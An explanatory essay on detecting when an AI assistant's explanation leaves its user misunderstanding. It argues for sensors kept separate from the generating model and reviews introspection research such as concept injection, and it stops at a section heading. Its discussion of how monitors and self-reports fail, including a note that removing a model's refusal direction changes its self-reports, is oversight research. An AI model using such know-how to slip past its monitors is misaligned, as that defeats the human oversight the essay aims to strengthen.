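# Detecting when an AI's output has left its user misunderstanding: separate sensors and the limits of introspection

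## The failure to be detected and what a sensor must do

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. People use assistants built on these models, such as ChatGPT, to explain contracts, diagnoses and computer code. An explanation can fail even if every sentence in it is true, because the reader may come away confused or sure of something false. Detecting such failures automatically, early enough to correct them, is an open problem in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm. There are good reasons to distrust the obvious method, which is to ask the model that wrote the explanation whether its reader has understood. These are also reasons to look for a detector that depends less on the model's own judgement.

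In an invented case, an engineer must approve a script that removes an old column from a table in her company's customer database. An assistant reads the script and tells her that it includes a backup step, so the team can undo the change if something goes wrong. The script does include that step, but it runs only if whoever starts the script adds an option to the command, and the assistant doesn't mention this. The engineer concludes that the backup is automatic and approves the change. Nobody adds the option, so if the team later needs the column, there is no copy to restore.

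### Confusion, illusion and false belief

The engineer's *state of understanding* is what she correctly believes, what she wrongly believes and what she does not know about the matter at hand. She correctly believes that the script removes a column, wrongly believes that the backup runs by itself, and does not know that the option exists. A colleague who wrote the script could read the same explanation and think of the option at once. Whether an explanation has failed therefore depends on the reader as well as the text, and a fact-checker who saw only the assistant's message would find nothing to correct.

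The simplest failure is confusion that the user notices. If the engineer had found the explanation unclear, she would have known and could have asked a question. A detector adds little here except by prompting people who are too hurried or embarrassed to ask.

An *illusion of understanding*, in which a user wrongly believes they have understood, is harder to catch. The engineer might think she can describe how the script works until a colleague asks what happens if it stops halfway, and she finds she has no idea. She cannot report this gap while the illusion lasts, though trying to explain the script may well break the illusion.

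A false belief caused by the output is a different condition. The engineer has an answer about the backup, but it is wrong. If someone asks her to explain the change, she will do so fluently, backup included, and hearing her own explanation won't correct the mistake. She can report her belief but not that it is false. Finding that out requires checking the belief against the script or with someone who knows it. The two conditions often occur together, but a person can understand most of a change and still hold one false belief about it.

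Psychologists measure the illusion by asking people to predict how well they can explain something, write the explanation, and then rate it. Aslanov (2025), in *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, used this method with 102 university students and everyday questions such as how zippers work. One group asked a customised ChatGPT, which returned texts the experimenters had fixed in advance. Another group received the same texts directly, and a control group received nothing. *Overconfidence without Understanding* reports that the chatbot group showed the largest gap between prediction and later self-rating, and wrote less accurate explanations than the students who read the texts directly. Since both groups received the same texts, something about asking a chatbot seems to have caused the difference.

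People can perform well and still overestimate their performance. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises two experiments by Fernandes and colleagues, with 246 and 452 participants, on logic problems like those in law school admission tests. In the first, people using a language model scored about 3 points above the norm but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points.

AI advice can also turn a failure that people would report into one they would not. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately chose a model that usually got their questions wrong. Without AI, people admitted ignorance 44% of the time and answered correctly 27% of the time. With it, they admitted ignorance 3% of the time and answered correctly 9% of the time. Paying for accuracy raised these rates only to 8% and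 16%. Because the researchers chose a bad model, the results are weak evidence of how often a good assistant misleads users, but they do suggest that few users will report a problem when an assistant is wrong.

### Why approval needs understanding

The engineer's approval exists so that a person can stop a bad change, but she cannot do this if she does not know what she is approving. Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, generalise this requirement as a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", the minimum understanding that a person in a given role must retain, while working with AI, for their oversight to be meaningful. The person must be able to check an output beyond its surface plausibility, reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when to halt and call for help. They argue that strength in one of these abilities cannot make up for weakness in another. For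 the engineer, meeting the threshold would mean finding the line that runs the backup, working out what state a failed run has left the table in, and refusing to approve until someone confirms that a copy exists.

Lin and colleagues argue that people come to understand a task by working through it, so their understanding decays when an assistant delivers finished results. Nobody notices the loss while the assistant handles ordinary cases. When something unusual happens, the person has to reconstruct what the system did and why, and can no longer do so. They argue that better models do not solve the problem, because rarer failures give people fewer occasions to discover how little they understand. They call this "empty oversight", meaning that a person still approves the work but the approval has no effect.

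Lin and colleagues could partly accept the objection that, if the assistant is right more often than the engineer, her understanding adds little and the company should drop the approval step. Where an institution cannot meet the threshold, they want it to redesign the interaction, narrow the human role or move the responsibility elsewhere. They reject keeping the engineer as the person to blame for a decision she was in no position to refuse. Their claim that oversight collapses abruptly at a threshold is weaker. They argue for it and draw it as a diagram, but they do not measure it or give a figure for where the threshold lies. The case for detecting misunderstandings does not depend on this claim, because a single false belief about a backup is enough to make an approval worthless, even if oversight declines gradually over the long run.

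### How much AI help changes what people understand

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested this in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* with 35 students, academic staff and professional developers. Each participant solved one small programming task alone, solved another with a chat assistant, and only read the description of a third. The researchers did not tell them that a comprehension test would follow. They then planted four errors in each program the participant had produced and five in an unfamiliar program for the unsolved task, and asked the participant to find them without help.

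| | Own code | Code written with the assistant | Unfamiliar code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Estimated time per error found | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

The times come from a statistical model that adjusts for the task, the order and the participant's experience. People did much better with code they had written with the assistant than with code they had never seen, and somewhat worse than with code they had written alone. The time difference between own and assisted code is only just statistically significant (p = 0.043), and part of it is probably due to memory. Participants said they had remembered the original text for 59.3% of the errors they found in their own code, against 34.3% in the assisted code. Each task was also only a single method, and several participants expected the difference to grow with size.

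A detector built on users' ratings of their own understanding would be coarse, but better than nothing. Before the search, 33 of the participants rated how well they understood the two programs they had produced. Eighteen gave both programs the same rating, 12 rated their own code higher, and 3 rated the assisted code higher. So more than half reported no difference, although the group as a whole showed one. Still, each extra point on the five-point scale went with about 20% less time per error.

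Users can sometimes tell when AI help has left them understanding less. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 students build a small web game, either with an agent that edited their code or with a chatbot that supplied only short generic snippets. The agent's users scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. But they also rated their understanding lower, and across the study, students who rated their understanding higher tended to score higher. These students largely knew what they had missed, and most of them still preferred the agent.

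AI help can improve understanding or reduce it. The overview in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) includes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants, in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains were largest among people who had asked for explanations. In trials by Liu and colleagues, with 1,222 participants in total, assistance lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who had asked for solutions. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so these contrasts may partly reflect existing differences between them. Still, the results vary too much for anyone to infer a misunderstanding from AI use alone, so a detector has to judge each case.

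### Sensors and their errors

The *generator* is the model that writes the explanation. A *sensor* is any procedure whose output is meant to rise when a given failure has occurred. A sensor can be a quiz question put to the engineer after she has read the explanation, a second model that reads the conversation and returns a score between 0 and 1, or a timer that records how quickly she clicked "approve".

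A sensor can also use the generator's *activations*, the intermediate numbers a network computes as it processes text. When the assistant's model processes the engineer's question, for instance, it computes a long list of these numbers for every word or part of a word. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations. To build one for the backup case, researchers could record the activations from many such conversations, note which engineers ended up believing that the backup was automatic, and fit a weighted sum of the activations that is high for those engineers and low for the rest.

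Every sensor makes two kinds of error. Suppose 1,000 engineers read explanations of this sort and 100 of them end up with the false belief. A sensor flags 70 of those 100, and also 90 of the 900 who understood. Its *miss rate*, the share of real failures that it does not flag, is 30 out of 100, or 30%. Its *false-alarm rate*, the share of sound cases that it flags, is 90 out of 900, or 10%. The two rates have different denominators. Because most of the engineers understood, even a 10% false-alarm rate means that only 70 of the 160 flags point to a real misunderstanding.

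Most sensors return a score, and someone must choose the level at which it counts as an alarm. Lowering the level can only reduce misses, but it usually causes more false alarms. To compare sensors without fixing a level, researchers use the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that the sensor scores a random failure above a random sound case, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two engineers with the false belief receive scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three who understood receive 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The failure has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83, wherever the alarm is set. With the alarm at 0.5, the sensor misses one of the two failures and raises one false alarm. At 0.35, it catches both failures and still raises one false alarm.

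### Why the sensor should stand apart

Safety engineers have long dealt with the question of what a sensor may share with the system it monitors. A nuclear power plant has a control system, which keeps pressure and temperature in their normal range, and a protection system, which shuts the reactor down if they leave it. Suppose both rely on one pressure gauge, and it sticks at a normal reading. The control system lets the pressure climb, and the protection system doesn't shut the reactor down. The stuck gauge is a *common cause*, a single fault that makes both the monitored system and its sensor fail.

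What is Nuclear's *10 CFR 50 App A* reproduces the American design rules for nuclear plants. Criterion 24 requires designers to separate protection from control far enough that a failed control component still leaves an adequate protection system. Criterion 22 says they should also use different kinds of components and operating principles, as far as practical, so that one kind of fault does not disable every channel. A common cause can still make the whole protection system fail, particularly if it runs on software, and the International Atomic Energy Agency notes that plants often back it up with another system of a different design.

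The engineer's assistant has a similar problem. If the generator left out the option because it processed her question as coming from someone who already knew the script, it may well answer yes for the same reason when asked whether she understood. *Decoupling* means designing a sensor so that what makes the generator fail does not also make the sensor miss the failure.

Using another model from another company does not guarantee that its mistakes will be independent of the first model's. Software engineers once assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. In "N-version programming", several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run together, and the system uses the majority answer. If two versions each fail once in a thousand runs, and they fail independently, they will fail together only once in a million.

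Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested the assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

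Individually, the 27 programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when their individual failure rates would predict about 126 if they failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Programmers at both universities made the same mistakes, so having taken the same classes does not explain them. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is sound in pure mathematics but goes wrong with a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lie on a line, forgot the case in which the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, and that people working alone make mistakes in the same parts.

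They cautioned that the result came from one application, that most of the programmers had little professional experience, and that the programs were short. They concluded that multiple versions may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that they are useless. Similarly, building sensors separately seems to make independent errors more likely without guaranteeing them. A second model may rate "the script includes a backup step" as clear and complete, as the first did, because any reader could easily overlook the omission.

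Whether two systems fail together therefore has to be measured. This may be impossible for life-critical software. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the independence assumption at the extreme reliability such software needs, because the failures are too rare. Joint failures are easier to measure in sensors for misunderstanding, because these sensors miss more often. If a sensor misses 30% of failures, a few hundred cases would show whether another sensor misses the same ones.

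### The need for ground truth

All of this assumes that someone knows which engineers misunderstood. Without that knowledge, no one can calculate a miss rate, because its denominator is the number of failures. Knight and Leveson used a reference program to identify failures. In two earlier experiments they discuss, the researchers counted an output as correct whenever two versions agreed, so they could not have seen an error that both versions shared. Validating a sensor by checking whether a second model agrees with it has the same problem.

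We need *ground truth*, a direct check of what the user understood. Lin and colleagues insist that such checks take place without AI assistance, because they are meant to show what the person can do when the assistant is absent or wrong. For example, we might hide the explanation and ask the engineer how she would get the data back if a colleague ran the script with no options and it damaged the table. If her answer begins with the automatic backup, her case counts as a failure. The question must not mention a backup option, because that would give the answer away. There are several other ways to test users, each with its own weaknesses.

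The user's own opinion of whether she understood cannot replace the check. If researchers label a case as sound whenever the user says she understood, a sensor that only tracks the user's confidence will have an excellent AUROC, and it will classify the engineer's case as sound every time.

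## Why a model is badly placed to report failures its own output caused

After the assistant sends the engineer its message about the backup, the company's software could use a hidden prompt to ask the same model whether she understood. Asking takes almost no effort, and the model can process the whole conversation again before it answers. The argument against relying on that answer has four steps.

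1. The generator chose its words using its *user model*, the information about the user that it holds in its activations.
2. When a user misunderstands, that user model was often wrong.
3. When the software asks whether the user understood, the generator draws on the same user model.
4. It therefore tends to report success exactly where it failed.

### How well the steps hold

There is good evidence that an assistant's model of its user shapes its output. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) expresses this as a formula for assistants that keep information about a user between sessions. Such an assistant produces an output o with probability p(o | q, C(u, x, q)), where q is the request, u is the user, x is the subject area, and C is whatever the assistant assembles from its stored picture of the user to handle the request. The user sees o but never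 C.

For explanations, the most important part of the model's picture of the user is how much they already know. In *ExPerT* (2026), researchers told a chatbot how expert its user was and had it answer to suit. Their instructions described a novice as someone with little prior knowledge who may ask vague questions, and called for dense, rigorous answers to an expert. They also told the chatbot never to mention the user's level, so that people rating the answers could not tell which ones it had tailored. Ordinary assistants also seldom state their guess about the user's level, so the engineer has nothing to correct.

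The user model also helps cause the output. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers extracted a compact version of a model's picture of its user. Changing the intent attributed to the user affected whether the model refused the same harmful request.

The link between misunderstandings and wrong user models is a selection effect. If the generator had represented the engineer as new to the script, it would probably have mentioned the option, and she would probably have understood. The generator is therefore more likely to have misjudged the user in conversations that go wrong. As an invented example, suppose it misjudges the user in 150 of 1,000 conversations, and 90 of those users end up with a false belief, compared with 10 of the other 850. The user model is then right in 85% of all conversations but wrong in 90% of the failures. The real share probably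 varies a good deal between tasks.

The weakest step is the claim that the generator draws on the same user model when it answers the follow-up question. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* points out that an assistant may assemble different states from the same stored picture for different requests. When asked whether she knows about the option, the generator could notice a hint in her messages that it missed when asked to explain the script. But those messages are still its only evidence about her, and it has already misread them once. It will probably misread them again in many cases, though how many has to be measured.

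### The argument in numbers

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 explanations, 100 fail because the generator wrongly assumes that the user knows a prerequisite, such as the option that turns on the backup. The other 900 users know it and understand. After each explanation, the software prompts the generator to report whether the user understood.

Suppose users understand 900 of a generator's 1,000 outputs and misunderstand the other 100. If the generator relies on the same assumption every time, it answers "understood" in all 1,000 cases. It is 90% accurate but detects none of the 100 misunderstandings. Its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives every case the same score.

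Now suppose a second look repeats the original error 80% of the time, so it catches 20 of the 100 failures. It will also wrongly flag some users who did know the prerequisite. If it flags 5% of them, it raises 45 false alarms. For comparison, the last row of the table shows a second look that misjudges a random 10% of users, regardless of the first look's result.

| Second look | Failures caught (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) | Accuracy |
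|---|---|---|---|
| Always repeats the assumption | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Repeats the error 80% of the time | 20 | 45 | 87.5% |
| Makes independent errors 10% of the time | 90 | 90 | 90% |

Accuracy is useless for choosing between these sensors, because the one that never raises an alarm scores the same as the one that catches nine failures in ten, and the one in between scores lowest. The sensors differ in how often the second look repeats an error from the first. As with Knight and Leveson's programs, nobody can work out this rate from how reliable each look is on its own.

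### Three faults behind a wrong answer

Three different faults, each with its own remedy, can lead a model to answer wrongly that the engineer understood. People tend to attribute them all to poor self-knowledge.

One problem is the *shared error* in the numerical example, where the model's picture of the user is wrong and its answer repeats the mistake. This can happen even when the model reports its internal state accurately. A remedy therefore has to bring in better information about the user, either by asking her or by using a separate reader that forms its own picture of her from what she wrote.

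Another reason is the model's *commitment* to what it has already said. Its message is now part of the conversation, and the model tends to continue in line with it. It might have spotted the missing option if someone else had written the message. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tests for this by planting errors in either the model's own turn or the user's. The natural remedy is to change the setting, for instance by having the model judge the message in a new conversation.

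A model's report can also fail to reflect its internal state. Its activations might represent the engineer as new to the script while it writes that she understood, because assistants usually write that. A probe could avoid this problem by reading the activations directly.

A model that criticises itself fluently can still have this fault. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) examines how six models misjudged writers' ages and then explained their mistakes. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, and 68 of its 114 used some form of the word "stereotype". Yet it had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence of the six when judging writers in separate sessions. The researchers conclude that such explanations are better read as plausible text than as a record of how the model reached its judgement. Six models are too few to establish a general relationship,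 but DeepSeek V4's results are enough to show that a model can still have a bias it has named.

The wrong remedy can leave the failure in place. A new conversation does not correct a shared error if the engineer's messages give the second reader the same impression as the first. A probe that read the generator's user model perfectly would find the engineer represented as knowing the script, which is the original mistake.

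Developers can test for each fault separately. They could tell the model that the engineer has never seen the script and ask again. If the answer changes, the model's picture of her was probably at fault. If the answer changes when they present the message as somebody else's work, the model was biased toward its own text. If a reliable probe shows that the model represents her as not knowing the option, but it reports that she understood, the fault is in the report. An answer may have more than one of these faults.

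### Introspection reaches the model and not the user

Even if developers removed the last fault completely, so that the model always reported its internal states faithfully, they would still not have a detector for users' misunderstandings. Zakharova's *Missing the Subject* discusses a definition by the philosophers Kammerer and Frankish, on which a system introspects when it represents its own current mental states in a way that can guide its behaviour. The engineer's false belief about the backup is not one of the model's states, so introspection in this sense would not detect it.

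A model with perfect introspection would accurately report that it had treated the user as someone who knew about the option, but that report would give no sign of a problem. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* also distinguishes what a model believes about its user from what is true. Researchers studying that belief need to recover who the model takes the user to be, whether or not the model is right.

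Faithful introspection would still be useful. If the assistant told the engineer that it had assumed she knew about the backup option, she could correct it at once. If it accurately reported that it was unsure whether she knew, that would also be a useful warning. But introspection cannot help when the assistant is confidently wrong about what she knows.

Zakharova doubts that language models introspect at all. She argues, among other things, that their self-reports rest on public textual information, which could equally support a judgement about another system. Her doubt matters less for detection than for claims about machine minds, because a judgement about the engineer can be useful without being introspective. A colleague who reads the conversation has no access to the model's states either, but may still see that the engineer has misunderstood. How much any reader can see depends on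 what the conversation contains.

### What a transcript can reveal

Let U be the engineer's state of understanding after she has read the explanation. Let T be the transcript, taken broadly to include everything the generator received or wrote: messages, files and any stored notes about her. Let R be the output of a sensor that works only from T. The *mutual information* I(U;T) measures, in bits, how much knowing the transcript reduces uncertainty about her understanding. A basic theorem of information theory, the *data-processing inequality*, then states that

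I(U;R) ≤ I(U;T).

Processing a transcript cannot add information about the user that the transcript lacks. This limit applies to the generator's own report and to a second model that judges the text. It also applies to a probe, which reads activations that the generator computes from the same input. A model's general knowledge of people helps it interpret the transcript, but the model still cannot distinguish two users whose transcripts are identical.

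Suppose 1,000 engineers send the assistant the same question and receive the same answer, and 100 of them misunderstand it. The transcripts are identical, so they carry no information about who misunderstood (I(U;T) is zero), and no sensor that reads them can do better than guessing. Now suppose 200 of the engineers also mention that they are new to the database, and that 60 of these 200 misunderstand, compared with 40 of the other 800. Without the transcript, the uncertainty about whether a given engineer has misunderstood is about 0.47 bits. Knowing whether the engineer made the remark reduces it by about 0.06 bits on average. The best possible sensor scores the newcomers higher than everyone else, which gives an AUROC of about 0.72, and no larger model or better probe could exceed that on these transcripts.

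The inequality limits how much any sensor can learn from the transcript, but it doesn't predict how close a sensor will get to that limit. The generator's report may miss most of the information in the transcript, and a probe or a separate reader may recover more, so these may still be worth building. Raising the limit requires evidence of user behaviour that isn't in the transcript, such as her answer to a question or the time she takes before approving. *ExPerT* uses evidence of this kind when it estimates a user's expertise from a summary of their typing behaviour.

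### Parallels in people

The classic evidence against self-report comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one study, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it had influenced them when asked.

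They also describe an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows in which women read a job application. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each detail had influenced each rating. Observers who never saw the application guessed the same influences from short descriptions. For ratings of intelligence, the women's reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects, and the observers' guesses correlated 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the women's reports correlated −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11 with the real effects, and the observers did about as badly.

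Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even an accurate report is not evidence of introspection if an observer could have given the same report. Each of these correlations is based on only five details, and the researchers chose most of the combinations because they expected people to get them wrong.

More recent work suggests that people know more about their deliberate choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people make 100 choices between homes or films that differed in nine attributes, then say how much each attribute had mattered. Their answers correlated between 0.57 and 0.86 on average, depending on the study, with the weights that best explained their choices. Observers who saw all the same choices and earned bonuses for accuracy did clearly worse. So people seem to have some access to their own choice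 processes that outsiders lack, at least when they weigh options against each other.

Language models so far seem to have little special insight into their own behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer under pressure. Even when the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated only 0.24 with what they did. Asking about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well, at 0.28. However, *Self-Interpretability* (2025) recounts that models trained to be risk-seeking or risk-averse can report that tendency.

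A report can accurately reflect the internal state that produced a response and still share the response's errors. The usual human comparison is *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), in which Kruger and Dunning tested students on humour, grammar and logic. The bottom quarter scored on average at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that people need the same knowledge to judge a performance as to produce it. Someone who does not know a rule of grammar will break it and then see nothing wrong with the sentence. After they trained weak students in logic, the students' estimates of their earlier test scores fell from 5.3 correct answers to 1.0, which was no longer significantly different from their actual scores.

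Statistical critics have since explained much of this pattern without appealing to psychology. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, note that a student whose true score is near zero can't underestimate it by much. They modelled the predictions of 665 students as the true grade plus random error, kept within the limits of the scale, and this model alone reproduced the familiar curve.

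McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, tested the explanation directly by having 151 people solve visual puzzles and rate their confidence in each answer. Weaker performers were worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, but only because they had less information about the puzzles. They used that information as efficiently as anyone else, and they were less confident than strong performers. McIntosh and colleagues found that the overestimation came overwhelmingly from the performance scores rather than poor insight.

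The popular idea that incompetence hides itself is therefore a poor foundation for the argument about models. The argument needs only a more modest claim, which still holds: without new feedback, a judgement about an answer can use only the information that was available for producing it. The results also suggest that ignorance does not always produce confidence. A model that merely lacked information about the engineer might report doubt, whereas one with a definite but wrong user model has no basis for doing so.

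Doctors are a closer match for the generator than the students are, because they have to judge someone else's understanding rather than their own answers. In a hospital survey described in Yale Alumni Magazine's *Doctor who?*, more than three-quarters of the physicians thought their patients understood their diagnoses, but more than 40% of the patients did not know why they were in hospital. The patients still gave the doctors high marks for communication.

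Doctors sometimes err in the other direction. In 17% of cases in the emergency department studied in *Inability of Physicians and Nurses to Predict Patient Satisfaction*, physicians underestimated how well patients would say they had understood their discharge instructions, and in 10% they overestimated it. But the study compared the physicians' estimates with the patients' own opinions, so it cannot show which patients had understood.

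People have this problem too, but developers have two options with a model that nobody has with a doctor after a consultation. They can erase the model's memory of a conversation and ask it to judge the conversation afresh, and they can at least try to read its picture of the user from its internal state.

### What the objections take away

Checking is often easier than writing. Kruger and Dunning acknowledge this with the example of basketball coaches, who can judge a player's technique without being able to dunk. A second look can help when the fault is visible in the text. If the software prompts the model to list every condition in the script that the message leaves out, the model may well find the backup option without judging what the engineer understands. But this check would flag the same message for every reader, including the 900 who already knew, so it would catch all 100 failures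 with a false-alarm rate of 100%. That is a good reason to improve the message for everyone, though experts would get longer explanations. Identifying which readers have misunderstood still requires information about them.

The user's reply weakens the conclusion more, because it is new evidence. If the engineer writes "Thanks, that's clear", the reply is of little use, since people who wrongly think they understand write the same thing. "Great, so we can always undo it" is much more revealing. Even then, the model may miss the misunderstanding if it wrongly assumes that the engineer intends to add the option, because the sentence would then be a fair summary.

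Some evidence also suggests that models learn poorly from such exchanges. *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that models could accurately repeat performance figures they were given, but struggled to assess themselves reliably from interaction. The argument that a model is badly placed to report these failures is strongest just after it has sent its explanation, and weakens as the user says or does more.

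Finally, some failures have nothing to do with the user model. The generator may write "before" where it meant "after", or drop a "not", and a second look has a fair chance of catching such slips. Suppose that 30 of the 100 failures are slips and that the second look catches 60% of them, or 18. If it still repeats the error in 80% of the other 70, it catches 14 of those, for a total of 32. With these numbers, a model's self-check is worth running, but more than half of the failures it finds will be slips. A developer who tested it only on planted slips would expect it to miss 40% of failures, but in use it would miss 68%.

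## How well models report their own internal states

If an assistant accurately reported what it had assumed about the engineer, she could correct any wrong assumptions, even though the assistant could not detect her misunderstanding. But a model can write "I assumed you knew the script" even if nothing in its activations matches that sentence, because the text it learned from is full of people describing their assumptions. Several research groups have studied when a model's description of itself depends on its internal state.

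### What a test has to rule out

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for a convincing test of introspection. One is *privileged access*, which means that the report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could work out from the input alone. If the assistant reports that it treated the engineer as an expert, but any reader of the conversation could say the same, the report is not evidence of introspection. Nisbett and Wilson applied the same standard to people.

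The other condition is *second-order computation*, meaning that the model represents something about its own states and does not merely react to them. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could be accurate, and it depends on the internal state, but it does not have to represent that state as a state.

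Such a rule might be enough for someone who only wants an alarm, but in practice it responds to anything that makes the activations large and misses every fault that leaves them ordinary. A generator that has confidently mistaken the engineer for an expert probably has ordinary activations, so the rule would miss that error.

### Concept injection

To check a report about an internal state, someone has to know what the state is. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by creating the state. Lindsey works at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and calls the method *concept injection*. It has five steps.

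1. Prompt the model with "Tell me about dust" and record its activations just before it answers. Subtract the average activations for the same prompt with other words. The difference is a *vector*, a long list of numbers that represents the concept of dust.
2. In a separate conversation, explain that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's network and will do so on some trials.
3. While the model processes the question and answers it, add the vector to the activations at one layer, which is one of the successive stages of the network's computation. If the activations are h and the vector is v, the model carries on with h + αv, where the number α sets the strength.
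4. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.
5. Run the same conversation with no injection, to measure false alarms.

A trial counts as a success only if the model answers coherently, says yes before writing the concept word, and names the right concept. Without the requirement to say yes first, the model could notice that it had started writing about dust and infer its answer from that.

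Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best of the nine Claude models studied, succeeded in about 20% of injection trials at the best layer and strength. The publicly released models in the study raised no false alarms in 100 control trials. Much stronger models have appeared since.

If we used this self-report as a sensor on 1,000 trials, 100 of them with an injection, it would catch 20 of the injections. If it never raised a false alarm, every "yes" would be right. But zero false alarms in 100 trials is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. At 3%, the 900 trials without an injection would produce 27 false alarms, so fewer than half of the "yes" answers would be right. At either rate, a "no" is very weak evidence that there was no injection. Even with no false alarms, 80 of the 980 trials with a "no" would contain an injection, which is 8.2%, compared with 10% of all trials.

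In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting a thought but added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. The model also rarely seemed to recognise an injected concept unless it was told what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had recognised the concept.

Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on a generator judging its own message. Lindsey made the model's reply a word it would not have chosen, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally answered no. When Lindsey injected the vector for "bread" into the model's activations before the reply, the model more often answered yes and made up a reason for the word. Injecting the vector after the reply had no such effect. The later judgement therefore drew on an earlier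 internal state, which is evidence of access to that state. But the judgement was wrong, because Lindsey had altered the state. A model's report on the engineer could likewise accurately reflect a mistaken user model.

### Noticing that something happened without knowing what

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large models with public weights. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B detected 4% to 54% of injections but named the right concept in only 1% to 14% of trials. Llama 3.1 405B did somewhat worse on both measures.

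Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". The guesses were unrelated to the injected concepts and tended to be common, concrete, pleasant things. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly and then guess at its content, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people invent reasons for their choices. In a second experiment, which supports this conclusion, they gave the model a hint by making the concept word its previous reply. The hint raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4.

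Part of the detection is also doubtful. At many layers, the injected Qwen said yes about as often when Lederman and Mahowald asked whether *another* model had received a thought as when they asked about Qwen itself. At one of the better settings, it agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said yes more often to the question about its own injected thoughts, so a general tendency to say yes doesn't explain all of the detection. Neither model gave a false alarm, but with only 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, the true false-alarm rates could be nearly 10% and 6%.

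An alarm of this kind would be hard to act on, because even when it is correct, the reason given for it may be as arbitrary as "apple". If the assistant correctly detected that something was wrong with its message to the engineer but could only guess what, it might rewrite the explanation of the column and leave out the backup option again.

### How the answer comes about

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced the computation behind these answers in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They found internal features, which they called gates, that push the model towards answering "No" by default. A very large number of weaker features, called "evidence carriers", respond to disturbances and can suppress the gates enough for the model to report a detection. When the researchers reset the most important gates to their undisturbed values, the detection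 rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept relied largely on other mechanisms in later layers, which fits what Lederman and Mahowald found without examining a model's internals.

The ability comes from the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Before that training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in 42% of trials without an injection and in about 40% of trials with one, so its answers could not be used to tell the two apart. In OLMo, a model whose developers published every stage of training, useful answers first appeared after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Training on good examples alone did not produce them.

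Assistant training also seems to suppress this ability. At one injection strength, removing the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. In 1,000 trials, 100 of them with injections, correct detections would rise from 11 to 64 and false alarms from 0 to 66. Adding a small vector, trained for this purpose, to the model's activations raised detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points with no false alarms.

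The miss rate of a model's self-reports partly reflects how readily the model answers yes. An update that changes the assistant's conversational style could therefore change the miss rate, even if the model's internal information stayed the same.

### Simpler explanations for correct reports

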